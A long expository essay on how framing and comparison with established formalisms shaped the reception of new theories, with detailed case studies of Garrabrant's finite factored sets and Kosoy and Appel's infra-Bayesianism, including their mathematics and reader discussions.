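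Even the equivalence proof may have mattered less than people's belief in it. Muller (1997) argues in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics* that Schrödinger's proof had gaps and that the two theories weren't equivalent in 1926. Kragh replies that physicists at the time accepted the proof, whether or not it was right. The name "quantum mechanics" originally referred to the versions other than Schrödinger's and now covers his as well, so the subject took its name from the less popular formalism.

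### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers wrote *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) about how innovations such as new seeds and medicines spread. He thought people adopt an innovation faster when they see it as better than what they have (*relative advantage*), consistent with their habits and values (*compatibility*), and easy to understand (low *complexity*). He thought they also adopt it faster when they can try it on a small scale (*trialability*) and watch it work for others (*observability*).

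Wave mechanics does well on all five. A physicist could test it on one atom in an afternoon and compare the answer with a measured spectrum. A replacement foundation for mathematics does badly because it is hard to try on a small scale and few people would notice any difference.

But these marks are easy to award once the result is known. In 1880 a supporter could also have given quaternions high marks, citing Maxwell's treatise as the demonstration. Researchers in this tradition have often asked people about an innovation after they adopted it, when they had reason to speak well of it. Critics, and later Rogers himself, also complained of a *pro-innovation bias*, the assumption that an innovation ought to spread and that people who refuse it are making a mistake. Economists who declined to draw causal graphs could make the same complaint.

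The attributes on the list are also perceptions, and a name or an example can change how complex a formalism seems. So the list doesn't really offer an explanation of adoption that is separate from framing.

### Eighteen million bibliographies

Historians usually choose famous cases to study, but citation studies can also include forgotten papers. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) examined which journals were cited together in each of 17.9 million papers. It compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur if citations were shuffled at random. The study called a paper conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in half of all papers, and said it had some novelty if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% for citations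 after eight years.

| Typical pairs of cited journals | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 9.11% hits | 5.82% hits |
| Less common | 5.33% hits | 2.05% hits |

Very conventional papers with a few surprises were the most successful type and also the rarest, at 6.7% of papers. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that new ideas are hard to absorb and that scientists deliberately display conventionality. They point to Charles Darwin, who began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of domestic animals, which his readers already accepted.

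The study doesn't show that a new formalism should stay close to the incumbent. It measured which journals people cite, and a paper can propose a radical formalism while citing only the usual ones. The conventional papers may also have been conventional in substance, so more colleagues were working on the same questions and could cite them. Nobody took a single paper and varied how familiar it looked.

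*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) used a stricter test. It checked whether 661,643 papers from 2001 cited pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. About 89% of the papers had no such pair. The most novel 1% in each field had 57% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited after 15 years, which raises a chance of 1% to about 1.6%. They also had 15% higher odds of ending up in the least cited tenth instead of the middle.

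These findings are compatible with those of Uzzi and colleagues. One of the highly novel papers, on how an epilepsy drug works, cited 42 journals, and only nine of the 861 possible pairs of those journals were new.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first two years, and more likely only from the fourth year. Their odds of being highly cited in other fields were 95% higher, but in their own field they had no significant advantage even after 15 years. Bayesian networks had a similar history on a small scale, since Pearl introduced them to cognitive scientists and the builders of expert systems took them up. An author who concludes after two years that a formalism failed because of its presentation may be judging too early or looking at the wrong readers.

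### When a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They compared the small fields of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active with similar fields whose leading figures lived. After a death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field and everyone else published more. Their 2015 working paper put the average increase for non-collaborators at 8.6%. Much of the new work came from outsiders, drew on different literature, and was unusually likely to become highly cited.

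This is stronger causal evidence than the citation studies provide. The merits of the outsiders' ideas and the way they would have presented them can't have changed on the day a star died, so something else had been keeping them out. Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. The stars themselves don't seem to have blocked them by controlling money or journals, but entry was weaker where a star's close collaborators held positions from which they could limit access to funding or publication.

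The effect is modest, however, and it concerns articles in biomedical fields, where researchers work in small, close-knit groups. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to other sciences and note that pure mathematics, for example, is organised differently. They also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. That can be consistent with the older physicists' failure to take up Feynman diagrams, since a person can accept that a method is correct without bothering to learn it. A new formalism can also spread before its opponents die. Tait defended quaternions until he died in 1901, seven years after German readers began learning vectors from Föppl's textbook.

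## How did the comparison with Pearl affect finite factored sets?

By 2021 causal graphs were the standard way for many people, including researchers in theoretical alignment, to model causes mathematically. That May, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a talk proposing an alternative, *finite factored sets*. He introduced it largely by comparing it with Pearl's work, and readers publicly discussed whether the name and the comparison had helped them. In December 2024 he and five co-authors presented the framework again with a new name, new terms and different examples.

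The comparison with Pearl seems to have interested readers and given them a starting point for understanding finite factored sets. It also led some of them to expect a theory of causes in the usual sense, and it emphasized a use other than the one Garrabrant cared about most.

### Small or large, even or odd

A *factorisation* of a set is a collection of questions where every combination of answers fits exactly one member. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, the questions could be whether a number is small (0 or 1) or large (2 or 3), and whether it is even or odd. Small and even gives 0, small and odd 1, large and even 2, and large and odd 3. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one factorisation, and the questions are its *factors*.

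The same set has three other factorisations. One consists of the single question "which number is it?" The other two combine the question of whether the number is outer (0 or 3) or inner (1 or 2) with either size or parity. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, counts 61 factorisations for a set of six elements and more than 13 million for a set of twelve, but a set with a prime number of elements has only one.

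The *history* of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. If the factors are size and parity, the history of "small or large?" is just size, while the history of "inner or outer?" contains both. Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common, as with size and parity. One question is *before* another if its history is part, but not all, of the other's history, so size comes before "inner or outer?" This order depends on the factorisation. If the factors were size and "inner or outer?", the history of parity would contain both, so parity would come after them.

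If the factors are statistically independent of each other, orthogonal questions are independent too, whatever the probabilities. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two questions are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third in every distribution that keeps the factors independent. It is the counterpart of the theorem that justifies d-separation, the test for determining independence from a graph.

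*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) gives an example that shows why the definition of conditional history needs an extra rule. Suppose we learn that two independent bits match. Either bit now reveals the other, but each is still enough to determine its own value, so without the extra rule their histories would not overlap. The rule requires that the condition can be checked separately on the factors inside the history and on those outside it. Checking whether two bits match requires looking at both together, so given a match, the history of each bit contains both. The bits are then no longer orthogonal, just as two causes of a collider become associated when a researcher controls for it.

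### Two bits and a third question

Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.8, and Y copies X but flips with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the data will find that X and Y are associated, but can't use a causal graph with these two nodes to tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X. An unobserved common cause would fit the data as well.

Garrabrant's method also considers D, the question of whether X and Y differ. The chance that they differ is 0.1 whatever the value of X. It isn't the same for both values of Y:

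- If Y is 1, the chance is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03.
- If Y is 0, the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

So D is independent of X but not of Y. The method takes the independence as evidence that X and D are orthogonal, meaning that their histories share no factor. Y and D together determine X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of D. None is in the history of D, so all are in the history of Y. The histories of X and Y can't be equal. If they were, the history of D would lie inside that of X, because X and Y together determine D. Since the histories of D and X share no factor, the history of D would be empty and D would never vary. X is therefore before Y, which agrees with how the data were generated.

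One reader objected with the example of height and age. Let X be whether a person is above the median height, Y whether they are above the median age, and D whether X and Y differ. Suppose 30% of people are above both medians, 30% are above neither, and 20% are above each one alone. The chance that X and Y differ is 40% among tall people, short people, old people and young people. D is therefore independent of X and of Y, so by the argument, height comes before age and age also comes before height.

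Garrabrant replied that the method is for probabilities in *general position*, meaning that no independence in the data is a numerical coincidence. Inference with causal graphs relies on a similar assumption. A median produces such a coincidence by design, since it splits the population exactly in half. With other cut-offs, D would generally depend on both variables. This resolves the contradiction, but the reader then asked which real cases are in the right kind of general position, which is harder to answer. The copying example works because the chance of a flip is the same for both values of X. A medical test usually has different error rates for sick and healthy people, so whether the result is wrong depends on whether the patient is sick, and the argument doesn't apply.

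### Seven slides before Pearl

Garrabrant's slides for the talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, began with the mathematics of factorisations and didn't discuss Pearl until the eighth of 18. The opening slides defined factorisations, counted them, and then reported that the counts were missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians check whether anyone has studied a sequence before. Garrabrant, who had a doctorate in combinatorics, the study of finite structures and how to count them, found this astonishing. The encyclopedia now lists the sequence as A338681.

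Garrabrant began the main part of the talk by calling Pearl's approach "really really awesome" and then accused it of cheating. Pearl's method starts with a given collection of variables, and Garrabrant argued that its results depend heavily on this choice. In the comments he gave the example of smoking, tar and cancer. Someone could describe the same facts with one variable for the total amount of bad stuff in the body and another for the ratio of tar to cancer. The two descriptions contain the same information, but a researcher who starts from the second may draw a different graph, and the data don't show which description is right.

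A table then paired Pearl's concepts with Garrabrant's. These were the main pairs:

| Pearl | Garrabrant |
|---|---|
| the variables one is given | every partition of a set (every question about its members) |
| directed acyclic graph | finite factored set |
| path between nodes | "time" |
| no common ancestor | "orthogonality" |
| d-separation | "conditional orthogonality" |
| causal inference | temporal inference |

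This showed readers who knew causal graphs what each new definition was for, and it is the kind of explicit cue that helped in the experiments on comparison. But the second row can mislead, because the variables in a graph are its nodes, and a reader who lines up the two structures may assume that the factors are nodes too. In Filan's June 2021 interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant explains that he thinks of factors mostly as independent sources of randomness. In the copying example, X and Y would be the nodes of a graph, while a factored set for the same data can have X and D as its factors.

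The word "factorisation" made this mistake easier to make. The slides described Pearl's choice of variables as "factorization data", then introduced a factored set as an alternative that didn't need such data. Garrabrant had to add a footnote to the 2021 paper to distinguish the word's two senses, since factors must be independent but Pearl's variables need not be.

The best example in the talk had little to do with Pearl. In the *Game of Life*, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the starting states of the cells. The history of a cell after one step is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25. Two cells are orthogonal if their blocks don't overlap. A cell comes before another if its block lies inside the other's larger block, which can happen only if it is earlier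 in the ordinary sense, so "time" seems a natural name for the ordering here.

### Predicting a move in Go

Garrabrant chose to present inference from data because it was concrete and he could point to something that Pearl's method wouldn't infer. He said at the end of the talk that many of the uses he was excited about involved modelling a situation without any data. The main one was *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

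Filan gives the example of a Go player who predicts what will follow from a move. The prediction affects the choice of move, and the move affects what happens. If the prediction is an abstract version of what happens, one might also draw an arrow from the outcome to the prediction. The arrows then form a loop, which a directed acyclic graph can't contain. Garrabrant hoped to avoid the loop by treating the prediction as a coarser description of the outcome. Anything that determines the detailed outcome also determines the coarser description, so in his sense of time the coarser description can't come later than the outcome.

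Causal graphs handle this badly because one variable is a deterministic function of another. Garrabrant told Filan that even determinism might be a distraction from his real disagreement with Pearl, which he called "variable non-realism". If two variables always carry the same information, he thinks it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable responds to. All of this was hard to see from a table of matching concepts, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that finite factored sets were a new method for analysing data and judged them as one.

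### "Basically a red herring"

Soon after the talk appeared, one reader posted a different introduction in the comments. It started from a causal graph, where each variable is a function of its parents and its own source of noise, and the noise sources are independent. It then dropped the graph and kept the noise, so that each variable can be any function of the noise sources. A variable's history is the set of sources it depends on, and one variable is before another if its history is a strict subset of the other's. In the copying example, one source sets X and another decides whether Y flips, so X depends on the first, D on the second, and Y on both.

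This version uses parts that a user of causal graphs already knows. It also shows how the old formalism fits inside the new one, because for variables that come from a graph, "before" means "upstream". The reader was inclined to accept the framework as a good generalisation of Pearl's, but wasn't "a big fan of the name". The name called attention to the difference between factored sets and variables, which the reader considered "basically a red herring". The framework would have been quickest to understand if it had been presented with variables and that difference had been played down.

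Garrabrant replied that his naming and presentation had been "biased by being so surprised by the not on OEIS fact", meaning that the number sequence was missing from OEIS. He disagreed with the reader's suggestion that a different kind of graph, with arrows running only from noise sources to variables, was the natural picture. He thought graphs seemed natural only to someone starting from Pearl, and the reader agreed. Garrabrant granted that a first introduction should perhaps lead from Pearl to factored sets, and said that for specialists in inferring graphs from data he might start with the reader's graphs before "throwing all the graphs away". He followed this plan in the paper that September, discussing Pearl in the introduction and then writing, "here, we take our leave of Pearl".

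Another commenter saw a case for the name because it refers to the step of splitting the world into variables, and a different split can give a very different graph. Garrabrant makes a similar complaint about Pearl. So the name identified something he considered important, even though it did little to help readers learn the definitions.

These comments are unusually good evidence about framing because the author and his readers wrote them at the time and agreed on part of the diagnosis. However, the commenters had understood the framework well enough to restate it, and anyone who gave up during the combinatorics is unlikely to have left a comment. The number sequence also attracted people. The forum note featuring the talk praised the apparent improvement on Pearl and called the new sequence "really exciting".

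Another reader, who had thought about the framework over "the past year or two", kept going back to Pearl's diagrams and was "not really sure why". This reader disliked combinatorics, partly blamed the explanation, and wished the talk had done more of what the alternative introduction did. The explanation may be partly to blame, but the reader knew and liked the alternative introduction, which had been at the top of the comments all along. Long practice with graphs could also make a reader keep returning to Pearl's diagrams, as the experiments on mental set would suggest.

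### Ten envelopes

Readers also questioned the word "time". One gave an example in which Bob opens ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three of them. What Alice knows depends on three envelopes and what Bob knows depends on all ten, so her knowledge is "before" his, although she got it from him. The order is the same if Alice opens her three first and tells Bob, who then opens the other seven. The reader thought the relation was less about causes than about depending on fewer basic facts.

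Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of time instead of causality. In his view a variable is just its information, so it doesn't matter how Alice got hers. The reader then asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that one thing is "before" another. "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," Garrabrant said, then offered several. The clearest is that if X is before Y, anything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, which means that whatever is useless for learning about Y is useless for learning about X.

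The comparison with Pearl probably caused some of this trouble. The talk's table had paired "time" with paths in a graph, and the talk used "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably. A reader who accepts the pairing will expect to learn from "before" what would happen if someone intervened. In March 2022 someone asked on LessWrong for the factored-set equivalent of Pearl's "do" operator, which represents an intervention. The table made this a natural question, but Garrabrant had borrowed only from the part of Pearl's work about inferring causes from observations. A more neutral word than "time" would have set lower expectations, but it would also have left out a claim Garrabrant wanted to make, that this relation captures something important about time.

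### Coloured shapes

Magdalena Wache explained finite factored sets in pictures in December 2022, after a workshop on explaining research. Her first example consists of a blue square, an orange square, a blue circle and an orange circle, with colour and shape as the factors. She treats partitions as properties, which readers already understand, and shows examples that are not factorisations, such as a collection with no orange circle. GreaterWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Finite Factored Sets*, lists her explanation with 189 points from readers' votes and the original talk with 157. Readers evidently wanted another explanation, though votes measure approval more than comprehension.

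Wache had met a lot of scepticism about the two-bit inference, so she checked it with causal graphs. She added the third question, D, as a node and looked at which graphs fit the pattern of independence. By also using the fact that D is a function of X and Y, she could rule out every graph except the one in which X causes Y. Causal graphs could therefore reach the same conclusion, but she thought people usually miss it because they would never think of including D.

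This made the result more believable, but, like any translation, it raised the question of what the new version added. One reader was "confused about what has been gained here" and asked whether finding the right factorisation was any easier than guessing D directly. Wache answered that infinitely many factored sets fit the data and that there was probably a formal procedure for finding causal relationships, though she wasn't sure anyone had written it up. She thought factored sets made the search easier because graphs become unwieldy once some variables are functions of others, but she said this was an intuition. The slides had listed efficient inference as future work, so the reader had found a gap in the framework.

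Wache also corrected a newsletter that suggested the framework might make future AI systems easier to interpret. "I wouldn't say finite factored sets are about interpretability," she wrote. She thought their main attraction was that they offered a different language for causality, and therefore for ideas such as embedded agents and decision theory. The newsletter's editors adopted her summary and explained that they had mentioned interpretability to give the work context. When a formalism has no well-known application, other people have to supply one. Rohin Shah had done this more successfully in his newsletter in 2021, where he presented factored sets as a way to reason about causes when a system must learn its own features instead of receiving them from a programmer.

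### Celsius and Fahrenheit

*Factored space models*, by Garrabrant, Matthias Mayer, Wache and colleagues, made a similar connection in December 2024. Mayer had posted a reformulation of finite factored sets the year before. The paper describes factored space models as a reframing of the earlier work. Partitions became random variables, factored sets became product spaces, and conditional orthogonality became "structural independence". Anyone who has taken a probability course will know the first two new terms.

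The comparison with causal graphs remained, but its tone and content changed. Garrabrant and colleagues call causal graphs a powerful tool, particularly when the relevant variables are known and at the same level of abstraction. They then focus on cases where these conditions don't hold. For instance, an image is given as pixels, but the causes of interest may be the positions of objects, which are functions of the pixels. Similarly, the temperature of a gas is a function of how its molecules move.

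They also prove that when some variables are functions of others, there is generally no causal graph that shows all the independences in the data and no false ones. A simple example is a sealed tank's temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and an imprecise reading of the pressure. Once we know the Celsius temperature, we learn nothing more about the pressure from the Fahrenheit one, so a graph that shows this can't have an arrow between Fahrenheit and pressure. By the same reasoning, it can't have one between Celsius and pressure. Pressure is then unconnected to either temperature, and the graph wrongly implies that it is independent of them. In a factored space, the two temperatures simply have the same history.

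The difficulty was already in the 2021 talk, in a table row that contrasted "graphoid" with "semigraphoid". Graphoids satisfy a rule that semigraphoids can lack. For a thermometer with two scales, the rule implies that if pressure is independent of each temperature reading given the other, it is independent of both together. Garrabrant remarked at the time that nobody should want this rule because it works badly with determinism. Few people could have seen from these two names that causal graphs fail on such a thermometer. The later version presents this failure as a gap in causal graphs, which their users can verify with their own rules. That resembles how Greenland and colleagues approached epidemiologists, and it gives graph users less reason to take offence than an accusation of cheating.

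Under the 2024 theorem, structural independence is equivalent to statistical independence in every distribution that factorises over the space. Garrabrant and colleagues present this as a generalisation of the theorem about d-separation. Mayer explains how to build a family of independent background variables from any directed acyclic graph. Structural independence between nodes is then the same as d-separation, and the order of histories recovers which nodes are ancestors of which. These two facts are enough to reconstruct the graph. Structural independence also applies to variables that aren't nodes, such as whether two nodes have equal values. Garrabrant mentioned such a conversion in the comments in 2021, but not on his slides.

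### After the new name

Most of the follow-up work has come from people already involved. The GreaterWrong index lists 29 posts from May 2021 to November 2025, 15 of them from 2021. Garrabrant or Mayer wrote or co-wrote 15 of the 29. The others include worked examples, two 2024 posts on converting factored sets into Bayesian networks, and a question about using them to learn causal variables from raw data. Only two posts came after the new name, and one of those announced Mayer's paper.

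That paper, which began as a master's thesis at the University of Bonn, is the main technical advance. The 2021 theorem covers only finite sets, while quantities such as temperature can take infinitely many values. Garrabrant had suspected that his theorem couldn't be extended to infinitely many factors, but Mayer proved a version for any number of factors, as long as all the distributions agree on which events have probability zero. He also applied the theory to finding a causal direction in what he calls a toy setting.

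The 2024 paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference so far. One co-author's university lists it as a working paper. There is also little sign that causal inference specialists outside this group have taken up the framework. But two years is a short time for an unusual idea, since highly novel papers in the citation studies began to do better than others only from about the fourth year.

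Researchers interested in abstraction could also relate two levels of description without replacing causal graphs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how a simple causal model can faithfully summarise a more detailed one. The theory extends the study of interventions, which users of Pearl's methods already know. Its stated purpose is interpretability, or explaining the inner workings of opaque AI models, which Wache said factored sets weren't about.

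Even if factored space models become popular, the new framing won't deserve all the credit. The 2024 paper also had new results, including the proof about deterministic variables, and five more people had worked on it. Some of its readers will have learned the ideas earlier from Wache's pictures or the comments on the talk. If the framework stays little used, that won't show that the reframing failed either, because under either name it lacks a practical procedure for finding the structure behind a dataset.

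## How did the comparison with Bayesianism affect infra-Bayesianism?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism on LessWrong in August 2020, nine months before Garrabrant's talk. They too began by pointing out a fault in a formalism their readers admired, in this case Bayesianism.

The comparison gave Bayesian readers a clear reason to care about infra-Bayesianism. It also drew attention away from the theories most similar to it, and many readers couldn't tell how much of the difficult mathematics they needed. Kosoy and Appel have since used other names for the theory in papers for machine-learning researchers.

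### One head, two tails, four heads

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. In the *realizable* case, the true environment is among these hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. The learner's predictions will then eventually match what happens, at least while it keeps to the same policy.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses Laplace's rule to show what can happen when a model's assumptions are false. The rule assumes a coin with a fixed bias and, after h heads in n tosses, gives the next toss a (h + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. If heads and tails strictly alternate, this prediction settles near 1/2, which is a tolerable approximation. The rule does worse if the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails. Five of the first seven tosses are heads, so it gives heads a chance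 of (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 2/3, just before eight tails in a row. The same kind of error recurs at the end of every run and takes longer to correct each time.

No real agent can make sure that the truth is among its hypotheses. The world contains the agent itself and often other agents just as complex, so a complete model of it wouldn't fit inside the agent. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

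An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit in this sequence is 0" doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian has to turn it into a single probability distribution that also assigns probabilities to the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian keeps the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0.

This is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. For a single event, it is just an interval, such as all probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. The agent values an act by its worst-case expected value over the credal set C:

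E_C[f] = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[f]

It then chooses the act with the highest such value, a rule called *maximin*. With the interval above, a ticket that pays $10 if the event happens is worth $3, and a ticket that pays $10 if it doesn't is worth $5.50. These values add up to $8.50, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to $10.

### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

Gelb's main example is a betting game with two independent yes-no questions. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, which is good at predicting both the answers and the player's bets, chooses which question to ask. The player may bet on yes or no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

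Bob is a Bayesian, so he has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whatever that distribution is, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2 for the question he is asked. Betting on the likelier answer therefore seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, and he bets. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His expected result per round is actually

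1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has the same probabilities for the answers, but her credal set includes every way Omega might choose between the questions. If she plans to bet yes on both, one member of the set has Omega ask a question whose answer is no whenever either answer is no, and her expected loss is $0.475. Every other plan that involves betting also has a negative worst case. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so she declines.

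Bob loses because he assumes that his bet is unconnected to the correct answer to the question he is asked. If he believed that Omega tends to ask questions he will get wrong, he would decline too. Gelb acknowledges this possibility but considers it an odd view of cause and effect. The example therefore shows only that a Bayesian with ordinary views about causes can't leave Omega's method open, because any single distribution makes some bet look good. It doesn't show that every Bayesian would lose.

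### How pessimistic is Ingrid?

Ingrid's worst case has to be consistent with what she knows, which here includes the probabilities of the answers. If a correct bet paid $4, betting yes on both questions would be worth at least 1/4 × $4 − 3/4 × $1 = $0.25, so she would play. But an example with a hostile predictor could easily suggest that infra-Bayesians always expect the worst.

The example also leaves out learning. As Kosoy explained to Filan, an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many credal sets and can discover that the world fits one of the more informative ones. If the odd bits are predictable under some of its hypotheses, it will probably bet on them occasionally and stop if it keeps losing.

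Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, make the point mathematically. They measure *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis will also do well when nobody is working against it, earning on average at least about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees.

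A reader of the 2020 introduction asked about a meteor that might hit while the agent is choosing between slot machines. Suppose the agent gives a 5% probability to a hypothesis in which anything could happen, including the meteor. In the worst case under that hypothesis, the agent dies whatever it does, so the hypothesis has no effect on its choice. But if the agent instead puts the meteor inside the credal set without giving it a probability, the worst case always includes the meteor. The reader pointed out that such an agent would spend a lot of time on tearful goodbyes, and the person who replied agreed. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore be very pessimistic or hardly pessimistic at all, depending on which uncertainties it gives ordinary probabilities.

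### A literature found late

Philosophers and statisticians had studied sets of probabilities long before 2020. Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and Peter Walley published a general theory of *imprecise probability* in 1991. The worst-case rule was also well known as *maxmin expected utility*.

The classic example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, and the second that it is more likely. As with Allais's gambles, no expected-utility maximiser with a single set of probabilities would make both choices. The worst-case rule allows both, because if the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case chances of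 winning are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020) says in its opening summary that the theory builds on imprecise probability. But Kosoy told Filan that she hadn't read much about the subject when she had the idea, and *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) reports that she and Appel heard of Walley's work only after finishing most of the research. They named the theory after Bayesianism, the formalism they had started from.

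nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in an online mathematics wiki, files the theory under imprecise probability. It describes two steps of generalisation. Credal sets generalise probability distributions, and the *infradistributions* of the new theory generalise credal sets. The name "infra-Bayesianism" refers only to the start of this chain. Someone who knows Bayes but not Walley could easily credit the new theory with the whole idea of using sets of probabilities. An expert on imprecise probability, on the other hand, can't tell from the name that much of the theory will be familiar.

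Still, Bayesianism was probably the right comparison for LessWrong, where far more readers knew Bayes' theorem than Walley's theory. The comparison is also accurate, because an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over its hypotheses and behaves like an ordinary Bayesian if each hypothesis contains only one distribution. Kosoy described the main novelty as connecting imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, but readers could have understood that description only if they had heard of both.

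### A convex set and a minimum

One reader, who had given up on several explanations, asked whether the heavy mathematics was necessary. They were tempted to summarise the theory as keeping a convex set of distributions, discarding any that the evidence rules out, and judging each action by its lowest expected value under those that remain. They suspected that this summary was wrong but didn't know why.

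The summary works until the agent has to update. In an example from the 2020 introduction, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probability for either. In Copy, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

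When the coin lands tails, the agent should clearly say "tails", since this helps in Copy and costs nothing in Reverse Heads. That leaves two plans for when it lands heads:

| If the coin lands heads | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows. If the coin lands heads, the agent can't discard either environment, because heads had a 50% chance in both. Saying "heads" now earns a reward of 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0 for either answer, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

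The solution is to store two more numbers with each distribution. The first, λ, is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has seen, which is 0.5 for both environments. The second, b, is the expected reward from the possibilities that didn't happen. This is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent then values each act as

λ × (expected reward from here) + b

and takes the minimum as before. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in Copy and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads. These are the values in the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

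The reader's summary was therefore missing two numbers for each distribution. Much of the remaining mathematics handles infinitely many possible outcomes. adamShimi points out that with finitely many outcomes, the main objects are points in ordinary space and linear algebra is enough. The two extra numbers are also unnecessary if the agent chooses its whole plan in advance and never revises it. The reader's summary nearly matches the definitions in a later paper by Appel and Kosoy (2025), where a belief is a convex set of distributions and its expected value is the minimum over that set.

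### Five years of introductions

Appel wrote up most of the 2020 sequence, and Kosoy supplied nearly all the ideas. They warned readers about its "math textbook issue", where each new concept depended on the ones before it, and offered a group reading on a chat server. One reviewer called the sequence their favourite work of its kind from 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it". By early 2023 Kosoy reportedly thought that only three people fully understood it.

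The first major retelling, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, came out in January 2021. In it, adamShimi thought the original sequence's intuitive explanations were good but called the sequence "really dense", because the theory was complex and its links with earlier research were barely explained. The retelling starts with the project's assumptions, such as that AI alignment needs mathematical guarantees, then covers related work and only later the new definitions. A careful reading was still supposed to take between two hours and an afternoon. Filan's interview followed in March, and an alignment newsletter writer credited it with finally making the sequence clear enough to summarise.

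*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a blog post by an outside reader, applies the infra-Bayesian update rule to the search for a phone in a dark room. A blinking light suggests that the phone is on the right. If the searcher ignores possibilities that the light makes unlikely, the rule works much like Bayes' theorem. If the searcher cares about them, the hypothesis that the phone is on the left can gain weight even though it explains the light poorly.

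In Kosoy and Appel's theory, that term keeps the agent to its earlier plan. The blogger couldn't follow their reasons for it after at least two readings, and instead justified it by the searcher's fear of a terrible mistake. The blogger summed up the theory as "imprecise probabilities for handling catastrophic downside risk", and so only partly understood it, able to apply the formula but with a different idea of its purpose. The blogger also asked why one couldn't always choose an uninformative prior. Bob's game would have been a good answer, since no single distribution saves him while he keeps his view of causes.

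People kept asking for a simpler explanation of infra-Bayesianism. In March 2023 someone offered $500 for one in the language of game theory, and a "very non-technical explanation" appeared a month later. Appel worked on a continually updated textbook and a set of exercises.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute then commissioned Gelb to write a new introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began to appear in 2025. The first part motivates the theory with Bob and Ingrid. The second teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, including policies, regret and what it means for an agent to be able to learn. The third introduces credal sets as a generalisation of this material. The 2020 introduction now begins with a note recommending Gelb's version, because the 2020 text uses obsolete notation and "is not optimized for pedagogy".

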